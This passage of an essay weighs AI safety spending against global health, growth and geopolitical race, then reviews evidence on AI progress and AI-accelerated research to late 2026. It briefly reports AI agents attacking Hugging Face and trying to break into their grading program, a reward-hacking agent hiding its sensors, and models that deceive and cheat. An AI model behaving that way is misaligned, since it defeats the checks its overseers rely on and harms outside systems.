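Rules that apply only to the largest models miss many present harms. Narayanan and Kapoor found that software for predicting crime or child abuse mostly relies on simple, decades-old statistics, so a law that applies only above a certain amount of computing power wouldn't cover it. A law about particular uses, such as hiring, misses the harm a dangerous general model may cause before anyone puts it to a regulated use. Legislators can pass both laws, but each requires votes and staff.

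Swoboda and colleagues give training data as another example. Someone worried about bias may want developers to spend their effort removing prejudiced and toxic text from the data, while someone worried about a system that pursues its own goals may think this does very little good.

Efforts to make AI safe can also cause present harm. Companies train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests partly by paying people to read and judge the chatbots' output. Many of these workers live in poor countries, and Mitchell notes that some have to look through horrific text and images, which does them great emotional harm. Better pay and psychological care would reduce the harm to workers but make safety training more expensive.

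Gebru's proposal would remove much of the competition. She wants small organisations to build tools for one purpose each, and admires Te Hiku Media, a New Zealand company that makes language software with and for Māori speakers. DAIR is building its own computing cluster for about $400,000, to replace cloud services that would cost nearly $2 million a year. A world of small, well-defined tools would have fewer of the harms she describes and no superintelligence, so it should also appeal to people who fear extinction. But large companies would have to stop building general models, and neither Gebru nor the campaigners for a pause have persuaded them to.

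## The view that other problems, or growth and national strength, come first

Present harms are not the only problems that compete with future AI for money and attention. Many people put malaria, poverty, climate change or nuclear war first. Others expect AI to matter more than almost any earlier technology, and conclude that their country should build it faster. Both groups deny that AI safety should take priority over what they care about most.

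### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Donors who have to choose between very different problems often compare them by importance, tractability and neglectedness. A problem is important if solving it would do a lot of good, tractable if additional effort would solve much of it, and neglected if it gets little effort now. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt defined the criteria so that multiplying them gives the good that an extra dollar does:

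(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The last bracket measures neglectedness. An extra $10 million increases a field's funding by 10% if the field already receives $100 million a year, but by only 0.001% if it receives $1 trillion.

Climate change is very important, but the world already spends more than a trillion dollars a year on it. Preventing nuclear war gets far less, at least from private donors, and the MacArthur Foundation, for years one of the largest, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. People who put nuclear war ahead of AI can therefore make a good case, because the weapons exist, we know roughly how a war could start, and few donors fund the work. But nobody can measure how much an arms control conference lowers the risk, so they can't also object that the benefits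 of AI safety can't be measured. People who put disease first can make that objection, because researchers can estimate fairly well how many lives a health programme saves.

### What $10 billion could do

In GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, a list from an American organisation that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, the cost of saving a life ranges from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for mosquito nets. In 2025 GiveWell directed $427 million to programmes that it expects to save 86,000 lives, or about $5,000 each. At that price, $10 billion saves two million lives. For AI safety work to save as many people now alive for the same money, it has to lower the chance of an event that kills all eight billion of them by

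2 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.00025, or 0.025 percentage points

A fall from 1% to 0.975% would be enough. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

Saving a life may cost more than $5,000 when such a large sum is being spent. GiveWell's *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs*, an appeal to donors from November 2026, forecasts grants of just over $1 billion for that year. More than four million young children die each year in poorer countries, mostly from preventable causes, but the cheapest ways of saving them might run out. If the price doubled, AI safety work would have to achieve only half as much. But a child who survives malaria may gain 60 years of life, while a catastrophe twenty years from now might take only 30 from the average person alive today. Counting years of life instead of lives would therefore double what AI safety work has to achieve, to 0.05 percentage points.

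These corrections are small compared with the disagreement about what the AI work would achieve. Suppose one person accepts the 5% chance of disaster that the median AI researcher gave in the survey, and thinks $10 billion would remove a tenth of that risk. This would be a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, twenty times what the comparison requires. Another person accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% and thinks the same money would remove a hundredth of the risk. This would be a reduction of 0.0038 points, less than a sixth of what the comparison requires. Neither person's assumptions are absurd, but their results differ by a factor of about 130.

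The two sides mostly agree about the arithmetic but disagree about whether anyone can know how much a given sum would reduce the risk of catastrophe. GiveWell bases its estimate for vitamin A on 11 large randomised trials, which it reads as showing a fall of about 20% in child mortality. Even with that evidence, its estimates of the cost per life saved range from $1,000 to $8,500 depending on the location. Nobody can run a trial on human extinction. If $10 billion did lower the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.975%, the world would most likely survive with or without the spending, so its survival wouldn't show whether the money had helped. Safety work can also backfire, for example by making a dangerous product easier to sell.

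A donor who wants to be confident of having helped somebody therefore has a good reason to buy mosquito nets. But someone who only wants to do the most good can't conclude that the number is below 0.025 just because nobody knows it. Such a donor needs some rule for acting without good evidence, and even health charities relax the strictest one. GiveWell recommends its Top Charities to donors who want the most certainty, but it sent 71% of its 2025 funds to other programmes.

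A large donor can also pay for both. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety, renewed its support for health programmes in *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025). Splitting the money makes sense if each field has a few excellent projects and many mediocre ones. An individual choosing a career has less room to split their effort, but someone who is a good malaria nurse wouldn't necessarily make a good machine-learning researcher.

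### If the arguments for catastrophe are weak

Other causes also look better if the case for an AI catastrophe is weaker than its supporters think. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad examines a claim that MIRI and many others rely on, that AI systems with almost any goal will seek power. He accepts that power would help many agents get what they want, but argues that this doesn't show they will seek it, let alone seek enough to disempower humanity permanently. For example, he would find more money useful for many purposes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

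Thorstad grants that training is imperfect and that AI systems will probably end up with slightly wrong goals. A system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't have much reason to take over the world. Examples of training going badly wrong mostly involve very simple systems. One agent, rewarded for having no visibly dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours to test drugs. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, a language model, which rejected it and gave sensible moral reasons.

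This is the least convincing part of his argument. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is poor evidence of what it will do when it has a task to complete. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face and tried to break into the program grading them could presumably have explained why that was wrong. But a break-in is much less serious than disempowering humanity, so the incident doesn't refute Thorstad.

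He is more persuasive about the mathematical version of the argument. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping its options open. An agent that is switched off has no options left, so most agents should avoid shutdown. "Most" here means most ways of shuffling the same rewards among the possible outcomes.

Thorstad replies by imagining Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most agents will go there and stay, so engineers could make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If that conclusion is ridiculous, there is reason to doubt that counting outcomes predicts how a real agent will behave. Someone who would rather help an old woman across the road than rob her would prefer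 to rob her if their values were shuffled. People learn their values, which is why most would rather help her, and AI systems learn theirs too.

Thorstad concludes that such doubts may make poverty, global health and climate change "relatively more attractive". How much more depends on how far the doubts lower the probability of catastrophe. The person who started with 5%, and expected $10 billion to cut it by a tenth, would have to lower the 5% to 0.25% before spending on malaria looked as good. Thorstad shows that some leading arguments don't prove their conclusion, but he doesn't show that the conclusion is twenty times less likely than people thought. His criticism of arguments about power-seeking also doesn't apply to disasters that people might cause with AI, such as an engineered plague.

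### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Some critics object to weighing outcomes by their probability, because a tiny probability of a vast harm can then outweigh everything else. Philosophers illustrate the problem with Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous magical reward. The man thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying. But however small a chance he sees of getting the reward, the stranger can promise one large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

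Arguments that count future generations can favor spending on AI safety even if it barely lowers the chance of extinction. Nick Bostrom has estimated that the Earth alone could support at least 10^16 future lives. Spending $10 billion on fighting disease could save two million lives. If each future life counts as much as a life today, spending the same amount on AI safety would match that by lowering the chance of extinction by only two in ten billion. Nobody can reliably tell a project that lowers the chance by that much from one that does nothing or slightly raises it.

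The comparison that counts only living people requires a reduction of one in 4,000. That is about an American's chance of dying on the road over two years, a risk that people wear seat belts to reduce. Defenders of AI safety add that the probabilities of catastrophe they have in mind aren't tiny, and even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is about one in 260.

This reply is right about the danger but doesn't quite settle what a donor should do. The chance of catastrophe may be 1%, but any one person can change it only by a tiny amount. A $5,000 donation matches GiveWell's programmes if it lowers the chance by one in eight billion. Similarly, a single vote hardly ever decides a national election, yet people don't dismiss voting as a Pascal's mugging. But voters know how ballots produce a result, whereas donors have to guess whether safety research reduces the risk at all, which is Garfinkel's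 doubt about leverage.

Refusing to consider very small probabilities also causes problems. Suppose a donor ignores any change in probability smaller than one in a million. The donor would reject each of a thousand projects that lower the chance of extinction by one in ten million, even though together they would lower it by one in 10,000, which is worth 800,000 lives.

### What a country should pay

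The economist Charles Jones doubts that AI will suddenly speed up growth, but he still thinks we should spend a great deal of money on reducing its risks. His working paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) starts by comparing AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up about 4% of its output to deal with a roughly 0.3% risk of death from Covid-19, and many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that high.

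He also uses the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from choices such as how much extra pay people want for a dangerous job. American estimates are around $10 million. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 a year, or 5% to 6% of output per person.

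Jones's model accounts for how effective the spending is. Each additional dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, and some of the risk may remain whatever anyone spends. People in the model care about their own survival and consumption, and the result doesn't depend on valuing future generations. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reports his conclusion that the right amount is at least 1% of GDP a year, which would be roughly $300 billion for the United States. If spending couldn't reduce the risk at all, the right amount would be zero, so Jones's result, like the rest of the case for concern, depends on people being able to influence the outcome.

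His model compares spending on AI safety with what people in a rich country would otherwise buy for themselves, so it doesn't show that AI safety is a better cause than malaria. It values a life at about 2,000 times what GiveWell pays to save one, and by that standard mosquito nets are worth far more than they cost. But the model is a reason to doubt that money for AI safety has to come from the malaria budget, since a rich country could pay for both by consuming slightly less.

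*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches an even more cautious result. It assumes that transformative AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year but might kill everyone at the moment it took over. In its baseline case, society should build such AI only if the risk is below 0.28%. If the risk is about 1%, society should also be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to remove it. But that figure is for removing the risk completely, so it is of little use in deciding how much to spend on research that might fail.

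### Gains too large to delay

Economic models can also support taking large risks. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* summarises an earlier paper by Jones as finding that explosive growth is worth an existential risk only if people gain nearly as much from each doubling of their income as from the previous one, or if AI greatly lengthens their lives.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 6 units of well-being, and AI would make everyone 30 times richer. If every doubling of income adds 0.69 units, a year of life rises to 9.4. People who care only about their own expected well-being should then accept up to a 36% chance of extinction. But if the benefit of extra income shrinks so fast that no amount of wealth can lift a year above 7, they should accept at most about 14%. If AI instead doubled people's lifespans and left their incomes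 unchanged, they should accept up to 50%.

The best argument for speed is therefore medical. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, called deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He agrees as fully as anyone in AI safety that AI will shape the future. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published a few months earlier, he expected it to improve almost everything people care about. He dismissed the fear that AI might kill everyone as a category error, because AI is code that people own and control, with no more wish to kill than a toaster. But software doesn't have to be alive to defeat people who want a different result, as the chess program Stockfish routinely does.

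The comparison with malaria offers a way to answer his point about delay. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean six million more deaths. The delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.075 percentage points. If AI would prevent every death, the threshold is 0.75 points. Delay could clearly mean a great many deaths, but someone who puts the danger at 5% and thinks an extra year would remove a fifth of it, or one percentage point, should still want the year.

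### From safety to opportunity

Judging by their international meetings on AI, governments have moved in Andreessen's direction. Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. After a meeting in Seoul in 2024, France held the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The change in titles is weak evidence, because each host chooses its own and the scientific report on AI safety that began at Bletchley continued to appear, but the speeches also changed.

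The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the AI future wouldn't "be won by hand-wringing about safety", and warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He didn't dismiss every safety concern, but suspected that large companies asking for safety rules were trying to keep out competitors. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

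President Trump took a harder line in September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that Trump, speaking in Ireland, said America was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that there could be guardrails, but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warning about "things that won't happen". According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he later called the warnings a hoax and wrote that the only safeguard America needs is a strong and smart president.

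Trump therefore combines two independent objections: that the danger isn't real, and that a rival would win if America slowed down. The second could be true even if the danger were real.

The second objection is the harder one to answer. Suppose two countries can each race or pace themselves. For either country, winning is worth 100, the rival's winning is worth 20 and a disaster is worth 0. Each has a 50% chance of winning if they behave alike, but a country that races alone has an 80% chance. The chance of disaster is 2% if both pace themselves, 8% if one races and 10% if both do. On these invented figures, a country can expect the following results:

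| | Rival paces itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country paces itself | 59 | 33 |
| Country races | 77 | 54 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 54, although they would each get 59 if both slowed down. This is a reason to seek an agreement that each side can check rather than to slow down alone.

The result depends heavily on how bad it is to come second. If the rival's victory were worth 90 to a country, the country would get 93 by pacing itself alongside a rival that did the same and 90 by racing, so it would have no reason to break an agreement. Trump thinks coming second would be worth very little. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that he said on 29 September that there would be a winner and a loser and "probably not" a second place. America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, which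 is a reason to doubt this. A lead in AI might last longer if AI speeds up its own development, but that would also increase the danger of losing control, which makes racing less attractive.

### The accord of September 2026

On the day he made that remark, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord gives each company four responsibilities:

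- controls on its models during training and deployment, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and hacking that nobody intended,
- an internal team to check that the controls work,
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator,
- a committee of independent board members to oversee the process.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. The terms don't limit how fast companies may develop AI, though the text acknowledges that governments might later turn its measures into law.

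The signatories immediately disagreed about what they had achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The controls on hacking are probably the most important part of the accord for the race argument. By signing, Trump accepted that models may break into computer systems without anyone intending it, and that companies can take precautions without losing to China, but he still rejects slowing AI development to make it safer.

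### The case for a slower pace

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts much of what people like Andreessen say about the benefits. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also rejects a halt to AI development, but he wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

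He gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first is that AI systems have begun to help build their successors, which has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. The second is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which convinced him that a more capable swarm with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

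Amodei would use the time to study current models, which researchers can learn from because they can act on their own, deceive and cheat. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. This fits the record of early safety research, which did best when people could test it on existing systems. He believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he gives no figure for the reduction, so nobody can yet compare it with the lives that might be lost because of a delay.

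Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise forbid such an agreement. Finally, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The evaluators matter most for the race argument, because a rival has little reason to trust a promise to slow down that it can't check. Amodei's phrase "pacing the frontier" links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an employees' letter, so the call for a slower pace didn't come from chief executives alone.

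Sacks answered that companies frightened by their own models could slow down without anyone's permission. He accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer competitors, and added that AI companies face enormous lawsuits if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. The charge of self-interest is reasonable, especially as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But a company that slows down alone is in the same position as the lone country in the table, and it may lose customers and staff to rivals that don't. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* also reports that Elon Musk, who backed the call, thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back what it produced.

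Amodei is closer to Trump on China than their quarrel suggests. He wants to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake America and its allies. This makes the plan easier to sell in Washington but much harder in Beijing. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. China would also benefit from lower risk, but it would gain little else from an agreement that locked in America's lead.

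In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed legislation that would require companies to assess risks, have their models tested and audited, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and regulate the pace of the most advanced development. By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

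In the same essay, Amodei disputes the view that the benefits of AI come with a fixed level of danger. He objects to picturing AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" because the odds depend on how carefully people build it. If he's right, calculations of how much risk to accept in return for growth leave out the best option, which is to lower the risk first and get most of the gains slightly later. He has less of an answer for people who think companies can't make such systems safe at any pace, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that.

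### Ranking and refusing to compare

Someone who puts malaria ahead of AI has ranked the two if they can explain why. They may think that an AI disaster is very unlikely, that safety work achieves too little, or that nobody should spend large sums without evidence from trials. Others can then challenge that reason, for example by asking whether the person also demands trials before funding work on climate change or nuclear war. Thorstad's argument meets this standard because he identifies the step he rejects and admits that his conclusion is only about relative attractiveness.

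Naming another serious problem doesn't show that it should come first, because there are always several. People also refuse to compare if they dismiss estimates of AI's dangers as guesswork but rely on equally uncertain estimates of its benefits. Andreessen counts the deaths that delaying AI would cause but treats deaths from rushing it as impossible. Trump expects AI to eclipse the Industrial Revolution, yet is sure that the disasters people warn about won't happen. A government that wants to race could give reasons for it, but it should be willing to estimate roughly how much worse a rival's victory would be and how much danger racing adds. People in AI safety refuse to compare too if they multiply any risk, however small, by 10^16 future lives, since no evidence about malaria could then change their minds.

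## What the evidence to late 2026 shows about the size and speed of AI's effects

Some forecasts about AI are now old enough to check. Marcus and LeCun expected larger language models to run into limits. The AI Futures Project expected models to keep improving until they greatly sped up AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected improvement, but thought organisations would need decades to make full use of it. Acemoglu expected a productivity gain that few people would notice.

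Some of these forecasts are about what AI systems can do, and others are about how much people use them or what changes as a result. A record score on a mathematics test doesn't refute Acemoglu, because his forecast is about economic effects. Nor does flat productivity show that Marcus is right about what the systems can do.

### The length of task a model can complete

METR introduced the best-known measure of AI capability in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on a collection of software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person takes. (The model itself may need only a few minutes for a two-hour task.)

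According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, an explanation by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, most models attempt each task about eight times. METR then fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a horizon of 16 hours completes 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, which is much shorter but uses a success rate closer to what most employers would want.

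The 2025 paper found that the best model's horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. Globaia, a website that charts data on AI, gives a doubling time of 129 days from 2023 onwards, which is about sevenfold growth a year. On its chart, the horizon rises from two seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026.

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To measure a model's horizon well, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and few of its tasks are long enough for the best models. A handful of results can therefore change the estimate from 17 hours to 40. Longer tasks would help, but METR would have to find skilled people to spend days on each one. The measure is good evidence of rapid progress up to early 2026, but it doesn't reliably show whether progress has sped up since.

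The tasks also come from software and research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) calls this an important limitation because AI's abilities vary so much between types of work. A model with a 17-hour horizon in programming may not be able to do two days of a site manager's job.

### An index and a used-up benchmark

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than fifty benchmarks into one score, so it can still be used to compare models after they have mastered any single test. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. One Epoch AI analysis found that the best score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. Another found a steady rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models that reason step by step before answering came out.

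By November 2026 the record score was 174, according to Globaia. That is 24 points above GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 15 months earlier, so the recent pace is about 19 points a year. Much of the excess over 14 points a year comes from one jump in November, and Epoch AI's regular recalculations can move scores by a few points.

AI models had solved every problem in FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, within 14 months of its launch. Mathematicians wrote the original 50 problems at research level, and the best model solved about 5% of them when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the only problem no AI had yet solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

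The two scores aren't strictly comparable because in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems, which left 43 problems in Tier 4. But even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, a perfect model would have scored 58%, so the corrections explain only part of the rise. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and had access to many of the original problems, which is a better reason for caution.

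Anyone who expected AI to stall before late 2026 was wrong, at least about the abilities these tests measure. The results don't refute Marcus and LeCun's narrower claim that larger language models alone aren't enough, because leading systems also use tools and long stretches of reasoning.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI. The question used to cover only the use of AI to produce goods or services, and EIG, an American think tank, reports that the share answering yes rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began to ask about "any business function", and the share was 17.3%. The change in wording probably explains most of the increase between September and November.

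The old question missed a lot of business AI use. *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, published by the expense software company Ramp, quotes the Bureau's finding that some people who answered no were using AI for hiring or accounting. It also reports that an economist at the Bureau opposed the change to the question because adoption could no longer be tracked continuously from 2023.

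The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that use stayed between 17% and 20% on the new question from December 2025 to May 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports a rise from 18% to 22% over eight months. At that growth rate, use would double in a little over two years, compared with about a year and a half on the old question. However, the new series is rising faster in percentage points, and neither comparison is good evidence that adoption is speeding up or slowing down.

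Most American firms are very small, so the share of firms using AI understates the share of workers at firms that use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, finds that the 18% of firms using AI in the winter of 2025–26 employed 32% of workers. Firms seem to predict their own adoption fairly well. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that at the beginning of 2025 about 9% of firms planned to be using AI within six months, and about that many were. In the spring of 2026, only 20% to 23% expected to be using it six months later.

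This survey counts a firm that drafts one advertisement with a chatbot the same as one that has handed its customer service over to AI. The consulting firm McKinsey asked about deeper use in *The state of AI in 2026*. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, the share scaling up AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with several steps on their own, rose from 27% to 40% in a year. But the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, although companies often spend money on a new system a year or two before it pays off.

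By contrast, leading AI companies' combined revenue has been growing faster each year. Benjamin Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 to date. Hardly any industry of that size has grown so fast.

The acceleration may come partly from adding companies together. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share of it increases. Suppose one company's revenue starts at 10 and triples every year, while another's starts at 1 and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third, though neither company's growth rate has changed.

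### More code than software

AI should affect output earliest in programming, because models are good at it and programmers adopted them quickly. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). At the top of that range, coding activity per release more than doubled.

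Jones's weak links are a likely reason, since somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, applies the same arithmetic to code, though this is his personal view and some of his colleagues dispute it. He argues that when code output rises by more than the remaining work should allow, either that work wasn't such a strict limit or people are writing less valuable code.

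Counts of releases and downloads miss some of the benefit. App stores don't include firms' internal software or the small programs people write for their own use. People also have limited time for new apps, so downloads might not rise much even if the software got better. The study is strong evidence against measuring economic effect by lines of code, but weaker evidence that the additional code is useless.

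### Young workers and productivity

The clearest possible effect on jobs is among young workers. In an August 2026 update to their study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 19% behind that of their peers. In the first version, a year earlier, the gap was 13%. They found no widespread displacement of workers.

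Economists disagree about whether AI caused the gap. It began to open in late 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared and few employers could have reorganised around it. Interest rates were rising then, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues try to rule out such causes by comparing workers within the same firm, since a firm with money trouble should cut back in every department. But a firm that hired too many junior programmers may cut only them, and the comparison can't distinguish that from the effect of AI. The pandemic becomes a less convincing explanation each year as the gap continues to widen.

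Productivity statistics are too noisy to settle the question. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that American productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, yet productivity was only 1.9% higher than a year before. Swings that large would hide Acemoglu's gain of 0.07 percentage points a year, and it would take several years to be confident of Aghion and Bunel's 0.68. Building data centres also raises output before anyone uses them. So far, the statistics can rule out only the most dramatic effects, such as AI already causing growth of 30% a year in a large economy.

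### AI in AI research

Economic data could remain unremarkable while AI companies used their own models to speed up research, as the AI Futures Project expects. The companies have begun to publish figures on this. Anthropic divides the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and estimates each month how much of it Claude does. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a general request and a person approves the result. According to Globaia, the share of work that Claude leads rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, though Claude had not fully automated any of the work.

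Anthropic made the ratings with Claude and checked them against ratings by its staff. Claude agreed exactly with staff 59% of the time, but two staff members rating the same task agreed only 35% of the time, which suggests that the categories are rather vague. A share of tasks also doesn't measure speed. If Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only a third faster.

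OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that take a researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours still needed human help.

The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up, and guessed that about 80% of it came from AI. AI contributed mostly by assisting researchers, since it couldn't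 yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

The estimate depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) and *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) report most of the alternatives below.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 |
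| Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's own figure, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |
| The index with other companies' models added | 1.4 times |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

The 1.4 figure may be the most accurate if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and has been catching up. It may be too low if those rivals tuned their earlier models to do well on the benchmarks. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

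Staff gave much higher figures in informal polls. Employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had given them with little thought, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a company by the same amount. METR (2026) had similarly criticized in May a staff survey that Anthropic used to argue that the risk from automated research was low.

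Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help others go faster, according to a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and might gain from looking fast. But METR said the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The doubling is the best available estimate, but it comes from one company and outsiders have to take much of it on trust.

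The unreleased models matter because they account for much of the apparent change. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that there was one jump in ability and no lasting change in pace. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.)

Five days after METR's report, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic bases this claim on "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model probably didn't meet the threshold by itself.

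### Whether the loop can sustain itself

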